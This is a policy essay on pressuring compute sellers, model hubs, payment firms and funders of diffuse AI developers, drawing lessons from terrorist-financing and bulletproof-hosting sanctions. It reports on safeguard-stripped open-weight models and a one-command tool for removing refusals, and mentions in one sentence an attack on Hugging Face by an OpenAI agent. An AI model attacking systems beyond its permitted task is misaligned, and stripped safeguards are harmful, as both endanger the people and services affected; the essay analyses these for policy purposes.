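# Pressure on the suppliers of diffuse AI developers: compute sellers, model hubs, payment companies and funders

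## Who diffuse AI developers are and what they depend on

A diffuse AI developer is a person, small firm or loose network that builds, modifies or shares AI models without a fixed headquarters or identifiable leadership that a state can easily threaten. Large AI companies such as OpenAI and Google have offices, executives and bank accounts, so a government can fine, sue or regulate them. It has much less power over a student who publishes altered models under a nickname. One response is to pressure the suppliers and funders the student relies on: the company that rents out computing power, the website that hosts the files, the firm that handles payments, and the investor or donor. The idea comes from counter-terrorism, where governments acted against the banks and charities that served armed groups.

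A business in that position is a facilitator, meaning it supplies something the target needs but does not share the target's cause. A supplier, or a small group of suppliers, is a chokepoint if most users of a service must go through it.

Nearly all diffuse developers start from an open-weight model. A model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. The maker of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, and from then on anyone can download, run and alter them. A closed model's weights stay on its maker's servers, where the maker gives customers access over the internet and can cut off anyone who misbehaves.

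### Hobbyists, pseudonymous teams and collectives

The most detailed study of one part of this population is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), from the AI-security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a website where people publish and download AI models), for safeguard-stripped models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. It found 3,471 original models from January 2024 to early March 2026, published by at least 1,055 accounts, 61% of which had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts, mostly different ones, compress and repackage other people's models so that they run on ordinary hardware. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies. An AI classifier sorted the models and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement, so the counts are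 approximate. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 safeguard-stripped models among more than 700,000 models on the same site, and the number newly created grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

The people behind the larger accounts vary widely. One is a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, including 364 in the sample whose safeguards had been removed. The most productive account, mradermacher, is pseudonymous, describes itself as a team and takes public requests. It produced 36% of the repackaged copies. A third is a community of about 4,000 members who convert models to run on Apple computers. Garcia and colleagues saw no explicit coordination between the people who alter models and those who repackage them. The repackagers use altered models that have been posted publicly.

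Some commercial firms are partly involved in diffuse AI development. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, some mainstream and some openly "uncensored". It commissioned one of the uncensored models from a well-known hobbyist developer, and community accounts then made 73 repackaged versions of it. A government could threaten Venice directly because it is a named company with published prices, but there is no such company behind the hobbyist models that Venice uses and adds to.

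Many small developers have nothing to do with removing safeguards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Projects like these may use the same hubs, chips and payment systems as other developers.

### Why direct threats work badly

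Many of these developers are known only by a username, so anyone who wants to threaten one must first identify them. That takes an investigation, which may be worthwhile for an account with thousands of models but is hard to justify for an account with a single upload.

Jurisdiction is the next obstacle. When a developer is in another country, a prosecutor has to rely on the police there, and what the developer has done may be legal under that country's laws. The base models also come from different countries. Of the safeguard-stripped models and copies that 10a Labs found, 38% were built on Chinese base models and 57% on Western ones.

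In November 2025, a free tool made it possible to alter a model with a single command. Over the next four and a half months, the number of producers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055, and their monthly output rose from about 89 original models to about 338. If altering a model takes so little skill, another producer can replace one who is scared off.

Commitment is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have surveyed these developers about their motives. Someone who gives work away has no revenue to lose, and someone who believes that information should be free may see a legal threat as confirming that belief. But the majority, who published one model and stopped, do not seem strongly committed, and a stern letter might well deter them. They matter least, however, because the supply is kept going by a few accounts that have shown more persistence.

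Even a threat that persuades a developer tends to come after the model has spread. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August, argues against restricting open models but concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Each safeguard-stripped original has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies held by other accounts, so a developer who changes their mind can delete only the original.

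### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

A supplier's leverage over a developer depends on what the developer is trying to do, and the three main activities require vastly different amounts of computing.

Training creates a model from scratch. The computer processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), predicts each next one and adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single arithmetic steps). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese company Moonshot released that open-weight model in January 2026. Epoch's estimate for xAI's closed model Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it labels speculative. An Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that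 in a real training run. At that lower rate, one H100 would need about 460 years to train Kimi K2.5, and 5,000 would need about five weeks. A hobbyist cannot do this at home, and a company that rents out 5,000 chips knows that it has a large customer.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller body of text, to give it a new skill, tone or set of habits. A common rule of thumb for the cost is six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 100 million tokens:

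6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about a millionth of the Kimi figure, or a little over three hours on one H100. Fine-tuning a larger model costs more, mainly because the chips have to hold the whole model in memory. But it still costs a tiny fraction of what the original developer spent.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. For a single user, the limit is usually memory. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the models and copies have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Amazon's open model Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would take up about 550 gigabytes at the same compression and need seven to eight H100s. Smaller hardware therefore limits users to less capable models. According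 to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top score on a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores twenty-three points below it.

A developer who wants to serve thousands of users or run many AI agents at once needs to rent chips again. Only small-scale private use avoids the computing suppliers almost entirely.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

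Diffuse developers build on models that others have trained, so the quality of the best open-weight model limits what they can do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published in June, reports that open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) measured the lag on 3 December as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

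Other measures give longer lags. Barry's Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only hacking and computer-security skills. The British government's AI institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are secret. One plausible reason for the difference is that developers, knowingly or not, tune their models to the public tests. Three months therefore probably understates the lag for the skills that worry governments most, and a reasonable range is three to ten months.

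Companies may hold stronger closed models that they have not released, as Raschka points out, so the gap between open models and the true frontier could be wider than it appears. The leading open models come from large firms such as Moonshot and Amazon, which are not diffuse developers. A government that wanted to limit how capable open models become would have to deal with those firms before they publish, because pressure on the suppliers of diffuse developers can only affect what happens to the weights afterwards.

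### The four things a developer needs

| Need | What it is for | Usual suppliers | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Training, fine-tuning, running models for users | Cloud companies, chip makers and resellers | The developer's own graphics card |
| Distribution | Publishing weights and software | Model hubs, the code-sharing site GitHub, web hosts | Another hub, a private site, file-sharing between users |
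| Payment | Selling access, collecting donations | Payment processors, acquiring banks, card networks | Cryptocurrency |
| Capital | Large purchases of computing, salaries | Investors, foundations, donors of computing time | Savings, sales, volunteers |

For card payments, a payment processor handles the merchant's transactions, an acquiring bank sponsors the merchant, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard sets rules that bind both the processor and the bank.

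Few developers need all four kinds of supplier. The student in Cyprus needs a model hub and some compute, but might carry on for years without an investor or a paying customer. Venice needs a way to collect payments from customers. A collective that hopes to train its own large model first needs funding to pay for thousands of chips. More ambitious projects depend on more suppliers, any of which can refuse to deal with them.

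Pressure on a supplier is more likely to reach the developers behind it if much of what they need comes from suppliers a government can press. It also depends on what developers can use instead, at what cost and after how long. Moving to another supplier, place or method is called displacement, and it can undo much of the effect of the pressure. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of developers use a hub that agrees to expel them, and that four in five of those expelled soon find another. The lasting reduction is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Pressing a supplier with a large market share therefore achieves little if developers can switch easily.

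The signatories of the Microsoft letter include suppliers of all four needs: the cloud companies Amazon and CoreWeave, the model and code hosts Hugging Face and GitHub, the payments company Block and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Visa and Mastercard did not sign. Facilitators are supposed to be indifferent to the cause of the people they serve, but these firms have a commercial and sometimes a principled stake in open weights, though no evident attachment to safeguard-stripped models. They can therefore be expected to resist broad demands harder than a bank would resist dropping one suspicious client.

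### The argument over pressing AI suppliers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for working through supply. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that states can deter one another with threats, which influence intentions. They consider "rogue actors" (terrorists and small pariah states) less predictable, so they want governments to limit these actors' capabilities instead, as governments already do by restricting access to fissile material and chemical precursors.

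Most of the resulting duties fall on suppliers. Sellers of high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Trusted sellers could get an exemption if they reported every resale. Inspectors would check that chips are at their recorded locations, and anyone caught with unauthorised chips would face fines, prosecution or a ban on future shipments. Under know-your-customer rules, AI companies would verify customers' identities before giving them access to hazardous biological capabilities.

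Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for chip controls on a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. That supports controls on training, but it is a much weaker reason to expect chip controls to restrain people who download a finished model, since somebody else has already used the computing power needed to make it. Hendrycks and colleagues appear to see the problem, because they also want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist, without which the chip controls would lose much of their point. They describe published weights of that kind as "irreversibly proliferated".

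A second argument for pressing suppliers is that no better alternative is ready. Researchers are trying to build open-weight models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) rated these techniques as still immature. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

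Opponents worry first about lawful users. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to run know-your-customer checks. According to the article, this would destroy the core of open access and probably stifle domestic innovation, while doing little about misuse at home. The 10a Labs data partly support this concern. Of 1,643 published applications that use safeguard-stripped models, the classifier labeled 25% explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. Expelling the student in Cyprus would remove 364 safeguard-stripped copies along with more than 25,000 other files.

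Much therefore depends on whether a supplier can tell its customers apart. Khawam recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A hub or cloud company under a vague threat of liability has the same incentive to refuse too many people.

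Opponents also doubt that the pressure would achieve much. According to a separate article in Just Security, export controls still work on chip-making equipment but are likely to fail where innovation spreads through open releases and fine-tuning communities on every continent. The signatories of the Microsoft letter add that defenders need capable open models too. Soon afterwards, in the summer of 2026, a Chinese open model helped contain an attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*.

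The US government has moved both toward and away from restricting suppliers. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. This would have put direct pressure on suppliers. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary vetting scheme. Mozilla writes that by September, Washington had debated a ban on open models and decided against it. In November the administration nonetheless restricted remote access to advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The same month, a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found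 that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

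## How governments pressed the financiers of terrorism

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency wanted to know what al Qaeda's members valued and how the United States could threaten it. In response, *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002) described al Qaeda as a system rather than a single target, made up of leaders, lieutenants, foot soldiers, recruiters, financiers and other suppliers, friendly governments, sympathetic populations and preachers. A leader who believes he is carrying out God's will is very hard to frighten, but a businessman who sends him money while living comfortably at home could lose his fortune, social position and freedom.

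Trager and Zagorcheva built a fuller theory on this in *Deterring Terrorism*, an article of 2005–06. In their account, a terrorist or supporter gives up when the expected punishment outweighs the expected gain:

chance of detection × punishment > chance that the attack succeeds × value of success

Financiers are sometimes less fanatical than fighters and value success less, so a smaller threat can deter them. A smaller threat can also be enough while someone is still raising the money, because the attack is then far from certain. If its chance of success is 5% at that stage and 50% on the day of the attack, a threat one-tenth as large would deter the same person at the earlier stage. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore advise governments to act against the early or more visible stages of a plot.

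Trager and Zagorcheva also set conditions for deterrence to work. The person must understand the threat and believe it, and the government must be able to harm something he values more than going ahead. He must also believe that the government will leave him alone if he complies. Even then, deterring particular individuals weakens a group only if replacements are scarce, and Trager and Zagorcheva concede that replacements often aren't scarce in terrorist networks.

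*Discouraging Terrorism*, a 2002 report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argued that governments should work partly through third parties because terrorists distrust their enemies too much to believe direct threats.

Many of al Qaeda's donors did not know they were funding it. *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a 2004 study by 9/11 Commission staff members Roth, Greenburg and Wille, estimated that the group raised about $30 million a year before the attacks, through money diverted from Islamic charities and through fundraisers who collected from both witting and unwitting donors. Threats cannot deter donors who think they are paying for an orphanage. The banks that moved the money had no interest in the cause and did not know what the money was for either, so governments gave them strong reasons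 to find out.

### From blacklists to bank fines

President George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13224 twelve days after the September 11 attacks. It introduced the main American form of designation, a government's formal listing of a person or firm for sanctions. Officials at the Treasury or State Department assemble a file, which may contain classified evidence, and conclude that someone has committed terrorism, poses a significant risk of doing so or supports those who do. They then publish the name. Americans may no longer deal with the listed party, and an American bank that holds its property must freeze it and report it to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs sanctions.

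US sanctions cover many kinds of support for terrorism. In July 2024, the United States listed three people who helped to finance ISIS, under a criterion that covers "financial, material, or technological support" as well as goods and services, according to the Treasury's internal watchdog (Treasury OIG, 2024). It has since used similar powers against web-hosting firms and cryptocurrency exchanges.

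Designation also has effects outside the United States, because payments between two foreign countries often pass through a bank in New York. OFAC's *Terrorist Assets Report* for 2019 states that banks around the world check the list and turn listed people away to reduce their own risk, even where no law requires it.

A 1996 law also makes it a crime, punishable by prison, to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organisation on the State Department's list. The list had 69 organisations at the end of 2019. Prosecutors have to prove what the supporter knew, often with bank records held in another country. Roth and colleagues found that the government sometimes froze a group's assets because it could not build a criminal case. This troubled them because a freeze can close an American organisation on secret evidence, and courts review it only afterwards and with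 deference to the government. Both the asset freezes and the criminal law have faced constitutional challenges.

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, lets the Treasury declare an entire foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern" and choose among five measures. Four require American banks to keep records or collect information. The fifth bars American banks from holding a correspondent account for the foreign bank, which it uses to make payments in dollars. Few banks with international customers can manage without such an account.

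The best-known case concerned North Korea, not a terrorist group. In September 2005 the Treasury proposed the fifth measure against Banco Delta Asia, a small family-owned bank in Macau that it accused of handling the proceeds of North Korean counterfeiting and smuggling. The proposal did not yet require American banks to do anything, but depositors withdrew about a third of Banco Delta Asia's deposits within days. Macau's government took over the bank's management and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. Other banks in Asia began dropping North Korean customers, apparently to avoid the same treatment.

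The Treasury did not make the rule final until March 2007. By then Washington wanted to return the money so that nuclear talks could resume, but it struggled to find a bank willing to handle it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank eventually passed the money to a small Russian bank. The threat of the rule had led banks to go much further than the law required, and Washington could not easily reverse this. The threat worked much less well on North Korea itself, which had boycotted the talks over the freeze and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

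Secondary sanctions are penalties on outsiders who deal with a sanctioned party. A foreign bank that does significant business with a listed terrorist can lose access to the American financial system, even if none of that business involves the United States. CUS's *US Treasury Report* (2026) reproduces an August 2026 listing of an Iranian in Dubai with links to Bank Melli Iran. The entry is marked "Subject to Secondary Sanctions", so a foreign bank that does significant business with this person risks that penalty.

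Fines made these threats believable. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion in 2012 over sanctions breaches and weak controls that had let Mexican drug traffickers launder money. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 and paid almost $9 billion for moving money on behalf of Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. Neither case was mainly about a terrorist group, but both showed other large banks how much they could be fined for breaching sanctions or failing to stop money laundering.

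The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, spread similar duties to other countries. At the time of the 2001 attacks, only Botswana, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and the United Kingdom had ratified the 1999 UN convention against terrorist financing, according to RUSI, a defence research institute in London. The Security Council then required all states to act against terrorist financing, and the Task Force added nine recommendations on the subject. Its members inspect one another's laws, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short. The recommendations are not a treaty, but banks treat customers from listed countries as riskier, so governments have a commercial reason to comply.

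### When a supplier drops a customer

A simple model helps to explain how banks responded. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance in a given year that a customer brings a penalty on the supplier, *F* the size of that penalty (including legal costs and lost business) and *m* the yearly profit from the customer. The supplier drops the customer when:

*p* × *F* > *m*

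A large bank might earn $100 a year from an account that could cost it $1 billion. It breaks even when *p*, the chance of that loss in a year, is one in ten million. If the bank puts the chance at one in a million, the expected loss is $1,000, ten times the profit, so it closes the account. A government that can threaten a bank with such a loss can get an account closed without proving anything about its owner.

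A small money-transfer shop might earn the same $100 but have only $500,000 to lose, so it would keep the customer until the chance of a penalty reached one in 5,000. The pressure is therefore strongest on large firms that earn little from each customer, and weaker on small firms with little to lose, where rejected customers are likely to go.

The model also predicts over-compliance (banks call it de-risking), which means refusing more customers than the law requires in order to avoid risk. Suppose a bank earns $50 a year from each of 10,000 customers who send money to relatives in a country at war, or $500,000 in all. It cannot tell which of them are risky. If it sees a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody in the group will bring a $1 billion penalty, the expected loss is $1 million. The bank would lose less by dropping all 10,000, even if 9,999 of them have done nothing wrong.

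If a check costing $30 per customer removed nine-tenths of the risk, the bank would make $500,000 − $300,000 − $100,000 = $100,000 and keep the group. At $60 per customer, it would lose $200,000 and drop everyone. Whether the bank keeps its lawful customers thus depends heavily on how cheaply it can identify the unlawful one.

It also depends on whether checking protects the bank. Trager and Zagorcheva's condition that compliance must bring safety applies to banks as much as to terrorists. If a regulator fines a bank that checked its customers honestly and missed one, the bank learns that it can be safe only by leaving the business. Real banks probably drop more customers than banks in the model do, since they can only guess at *p* and their compliance officers worry about their own careers.

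### What the pressure achieved

Governments have frozen little terrorist money. ABA Banking Journal's *OFAC Releases 2014 Terrorist Assets Report* (2015) put the terrorist assets blocked in the United States at $21.8 million at the end of 2014. The figure was about $63 million at the end of 2019, when OFAC's main terrorism list held 1,626 people and organisations, or about $39,000 per name. Peter Neumann, a professor of security studies at King's College London, compared the amount frozen worldwide with ISIS's budget in "Don't Follow the Money", a 2017 Foreign Affairs essay reprinted as *The Problem With the War on Terrorist Financing*. Less than $60 million was frozen in 2015, about 3.5% of an ISIS budget of up to $1.7 billion that year.

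The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the total of frozen assets falls when courts award some of them to victims of terrorism, and it leaves out money that donors were too frightened to send. But Roth and colleagues, who had access to classified files and thought freezes had some deterrent value, also found that governments froze few funds after the first months.

Attacks also cost little. Roth and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 plot at $400,000 to $500,000, less than 2% of what al Qaeda raised in a year. The Washington Institute's *Follow the Money* (2008) gives about $15,000 for the London bombings of 2005 and about $10,000 for the Madrid train bombings of 2004. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) used court records and press reports to study 40 cells that had plotted attacks between 1994 and 2013. Oftedal estimated that three-quarters of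 the plots cost less than $10,000, and the most common source of money was the members' own wages and savings. She found that 90% of the cells raised some of their own money and half raised all of it. Neumann overstates this research when he cites it as showing that more than 90% of cells were "self-funded".

The Washington Institute's *Accounting for Terror* (2005) disputes that terrorism is cheap, which is a fair objection for large organisations. Before 2001 al Qaeda spent about $20 million a year supporting the Taliban, about forty times the cost of its largest attack. Expenses on that scale make an organisation vulnerable to financial pressure in a way that a small group with a rented van is not.

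Oftedal's data fit this distinction. After 2001 a smaller share of European cells received money from other terrorists, and she considers tougher financial controls a likely reason. More cells funded themselves by legal means, which are harder to detect. Al Qaeda's budget also fell, but the cause is less clear. The group had lost its base in Afghanistan, and after it attacked targets inside Saudi Arabia in 2003, Saudi donors became less sympathetic and the authorities stricter.

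Terrorists also moved their money out of the banks, sending it by courier or through hawala, in which a broker takes cash in one country, a partner pays out the same value in another, and the two settle up later. The new rules did not cause all of this shift, because al Qaeda had already turned to couriers and informal brokers after its leader moved to Afghanistan in 1996. The pattern has lasted. Treasury OIG (2024) reported in February that ISIS dug up buried cash, smuggled it through Iraq and Syria, and fed it into hawala networks, and that it was using cryptocurrency more. In September Treasury OIG (2024) put the group's remaining funds at $10–20 million, mostly in cash and other liquid assets.

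Terrorists can also return to old methods. Katherine Bauer and Matthew Levitt, writing for ICCT (2022), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, observe that terrorists have gone back to abusing charities after the authorities had effectively curtailed this for a time.

### Somali remittances and the cost to lawful customers

After Somalia's government and banking system collapsed in the early 1990s, many Somalis fled abroad. The 9/11 Commission's *Al-Barakaat Case Study* recounts that those who settled in the United States needed a safe and quick way to move their earnings, which al-Barakaat, a company with outlets around the world, provided. American intelligence believed that some of the company's income reached Osama bin Laden, and shortly after September 11 the US government froze its assets and seized its records.

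The FBI then examined the company's books, with unusually full help from the United Arab Emirates, and could not establish the link. The American outlets sued, and most of the money frozen in the United States went back to its owners. OFAC maintained that it had met the legal standard for designation. It may have, but that would mean the standard allowed the government to close a service many families depended on because of a suspicion that a thorough investigation failed to confirm.

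Roth and colleagues distinguished between showing that someone has links to terrorists, such as shared acquaintances or phone calls, and showing that he pays them. This distinction mattered for two Islamic charities in Illinois, which OFAC's freeze effectively put out of business. Prosecutors never charged one charity, and they convicted the head of the other of offences unrelated to terrorism.

Banks later withdrew from Somali remittances without any such order. According to Neumann, the last American bank to offer these transfers stopped in early 2015, when 40% of Somalia's population depended on money from abroad. The supplier's model predicts roughly this, since each transfer earns little, the possible fine is enormous, and a bank in Minneapolis can learn little about a recipient in Mogadishu. Banks also closed accounts belonging to refugees and to charities in war zones. Many immigrants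 turned to hawala brokers, who ask for little identification and keep no central records, so the authorities could see less of the money than before.

### Whether it was worth doing

Neumann concludes that the war on terrorist financing has failed and that there is no evidence it ever stopped a terrorist campaign. ISIS lost money mainly because it lost territory and oil wells. In one day in January 2016, American bombers destroyed tens of millions of dollars at its cash depots. Neumann says this was more than the international financial system had seized since the group declared its caliphate.

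Levitt and Bauer (2017), who had both worked at the Treasury, answered in *Can Bankers Fight Terrorism?* that financial tools were only ever part of a broader strategy. They argued that information from banks had helped the military choose those targets, and that sanctions discourage rich sympathisers with businesses to protect. They also gave examples of groups that ran short of money. The Philippine group Abu Sayyaf reportedly abandoned plans to bomb Manila in 2006 for lack of funds, and in 2007 al Qaeda's finance chief complained that hundreds of volunteers were ready for suicide missions but he could not pay to equip them.

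Neither side produced systematic data, and good data would be hard to get because a donor who is deterred leaves no trace. The examples suggest that lack of money sometimes constrained organisations, but they do little to weaken Neumann's point about cheap attacks.

The stronger part of the defence is that tracking money produces intelligence. Roth and colleagues had already concluded in 2004 that cutting off al Qaeda's money was close to impossible, but that following it was a very effective way to find people and disrupt plots. Banks could not identify terrorists unaided, because the hijackers' transactions looked ordinary, but they could supply accurate records once investigators had a name. Cutting off money conflicts with following it, because when a bank protects itself by dropping a suspicious customer, investigators lose sight of that customer.

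### Conditions for success and where AI differs

Pressure on suppliers has worked best when the targeted organisations had to keep buying a service from a few large firms, and when those firms had much more to lose than to gain from the business and had a list of names to refuse. Dollar payments came close to meeting these conditions.

Other governments also had to help. Davis and Jenkins warned that getting friendly states to apply pressure was harder than finding ways to apply it. Al Haramain, a Saudi charity with offices in at least 50 countries, shows how slow this can be. American intelligence had reports from 1996 that some branches supported terrorists. The American and Saudi governments froze the assets of two branches in March 2002 and nine more in 2004, and Saudi Arabia announced only after that that it would dissolve the charity.

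Unlike money, an AI model can be copied. A group that spends its money has to raise more, and each new transfer gives the authorities another chance to intervene. A developer who already has a model's weights doesn't need to get them again, so if a hub expels him, he loses his audience but keeps the model. Large training runs are more exposed to pressure because they depend on a continuing supply of chips, much as al Qaeda needed its $30 million every year. Fine-tuning a small model takes far less computing power, just as the $10,000 plot took far less money.

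Most customers of banks and AI suppliers are law-abiding. Banks can check customers' names against a government list, but AI suppliers have no equivalent list of forbidden developers, and removing a model's safeguards is not generally a crime. The term "technological support" might well cover computing or hosting for a listed terrorist, but a government would first have to connect a pseudonymous developer with terrorism.

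The profit side of the model is also worse for AI users than it was for Somali families, because a hub earns little or nothing directly from a free account, so *m* is close to zero. If the hub faced a large fine for hosting a prohibited AI model, even a tiny chance of being fined would be enough reason to close the account.

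## Sanctions on criminal hosting companies and crypto exchanges

Governments have also sanctioned digital suppliers, mainly companies that rent servers to criminals and exchanges that trade the criminals' cryptocurrency. These businesses resemble the suppliers of AI developers more closely than banks do, because they own little, rarely meet their customers and can reopen under another name in another country.

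A hosting company rents out servers, the computers that run websites and other online services. An ordinary host may cut off a customer after receiving complaints, but bulletproof hosts advertise that they ignore complaints and legal requests. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) describes one of them, the Russian-speaking firm Virtualine, which offered hosting for "all illegal/black hat activities" and boasted about how much abuse it had ignored.

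### McColo and MaxiDed

Early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks, so other companies could find and isolate them. McColo, a host in California, housed the control servers of several large botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam. In November 2008 the journalist Brian Krebs showed evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and they cut it off. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters almost overnight. By late March 2009, Google's email-security service was measuring as much spam as before the cutoff.

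If spam fell by 70% and then climbed back steadily over four and a half months, the shutdown prevented about 0.7 × 4.5 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.6 months' worth of spam. Spam could recover because the computers sending it were still infected and needed only new control servers. A few days after the shutdown, McColo briefly got back online through another network company, and the operators of one botnet used those hours to move their control servers to Russia.

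Later hosts avoided depending on one network. Dutch and Thai police closed MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host, in May 2018 and seized more than seven years of its records. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the business from those records. MaxiDed had no network of its own and worked mainly as a marketplace. Fourteen outside merchants listed servers they could rent from ordinary hosting companies and stated which kinds of abuse they would allow. A customer paid MaxiDed in advance, the merchant then rented the server, and MaxiDed kept 20% of the price.

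The servers MaxiDed sold came from 394 ordinary hosting companies, and fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-tolerant ones. Noroozian and colleagues doubt that pressing these fifteen would have achieved much, because the merchants could have moved to the hundreds of others. Supply already exceeded demand, and customers had bought only about a fifth of the abuse-tolerant packages on offer.

Most of the 394 companies would also have struggled to recognise MaxiDed's business. Noroozian and colleagues checked the public registration records of servers at 22 reputable suppliers. Only 24% of the records showed that the supplier had passed the server's address to another party, and none named MaxiDed.

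MaxiDed had $3.4 million in revenue over the period and about $280,000 in profit before staff and office costs. A typical dedicated server cost $146 a month if the merchant allowed abuse and $95 if not. Packages that allowed the riskiest activities cost about three and a half times as much as ordinary ones. Customers also carried most of the risk of a shutdown, since they paid in advance and got no refund. Those with the riskiest activities typically rented for one month at a time instead of three, and lost a median of six days when a supplier closed their server early.

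Noroozian and colleagues suggest that with profits this small, even a modest rise in costs might make such a business unsustainable. That may not be so, since MaxiDed lost about $306,000 in 2017 and kept going, perhaps because its owners also used it to get servers for DepFile, a file-sharing site that earned them about $4.4 million. The files DepFile distributed included child sexual abuse material.

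### Zservers, Aeza and Media Land

In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company that had served the ransomware group LockBit. Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline soon afterwards.

On 1 July the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a hosting company in St Petersburg, along with its British branch, two Russian subsidiaries and four of its leaders. According to the Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, Aeza's customers included ransomware gangs, sellers of password-stealing software and a Russian drug market. In the same announcement, the Treasury warned that it can fine companies that breach sanctions unknowingly, so an ordinary host could be fined for unwittingly renting servers to an Aeza front company.

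Russian police had already arrested Aeza's chief executive and its general director in April over the drug market, and another part-owner was running the company.

Aeza's next step depended on how the internet directs traffic. Every server has an address, and hosting companies hold addresses in blocks. Each network has an identifying number and announces to other networks which blocks it can reach. If a second network starts announcing the same block, the traffic goes there instead, and customers can keep their addresses. Anyone blocking Aeza by its old network number would no longer block those customers.

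On 20 July, nineteen days after the designation, the security company Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's IP addresses start moving to a network run by Hypercore. Hypercore had received its network number only on 10 July, but its network already had more than 2,100 addresses, which was unusually fast growth. Silent Push thought Aeza had either renamed itself or handed over to a close associate.

On 19 November, the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as a British front for Aeza, and the United States also sanctioned Aeza's new director and front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*. By then Aeza had been using the replacement network for four months.

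Those sanctions did not shut down Aeza's infrastructure either. In October 2026 the digital-security non-profit Qurium published an investigation titled *AEZA infrastructure thrives despite sanctions*. In *Семь бед — один ребрендинг*, a Russian news report on the findings, Antipov (2026) reported that the infrastructure had grown from 6,400 to 137,000 addresses over four years. The sanctions were only fifteen months old, so some of that growth probably came before them, but they evidently did not reverse it.

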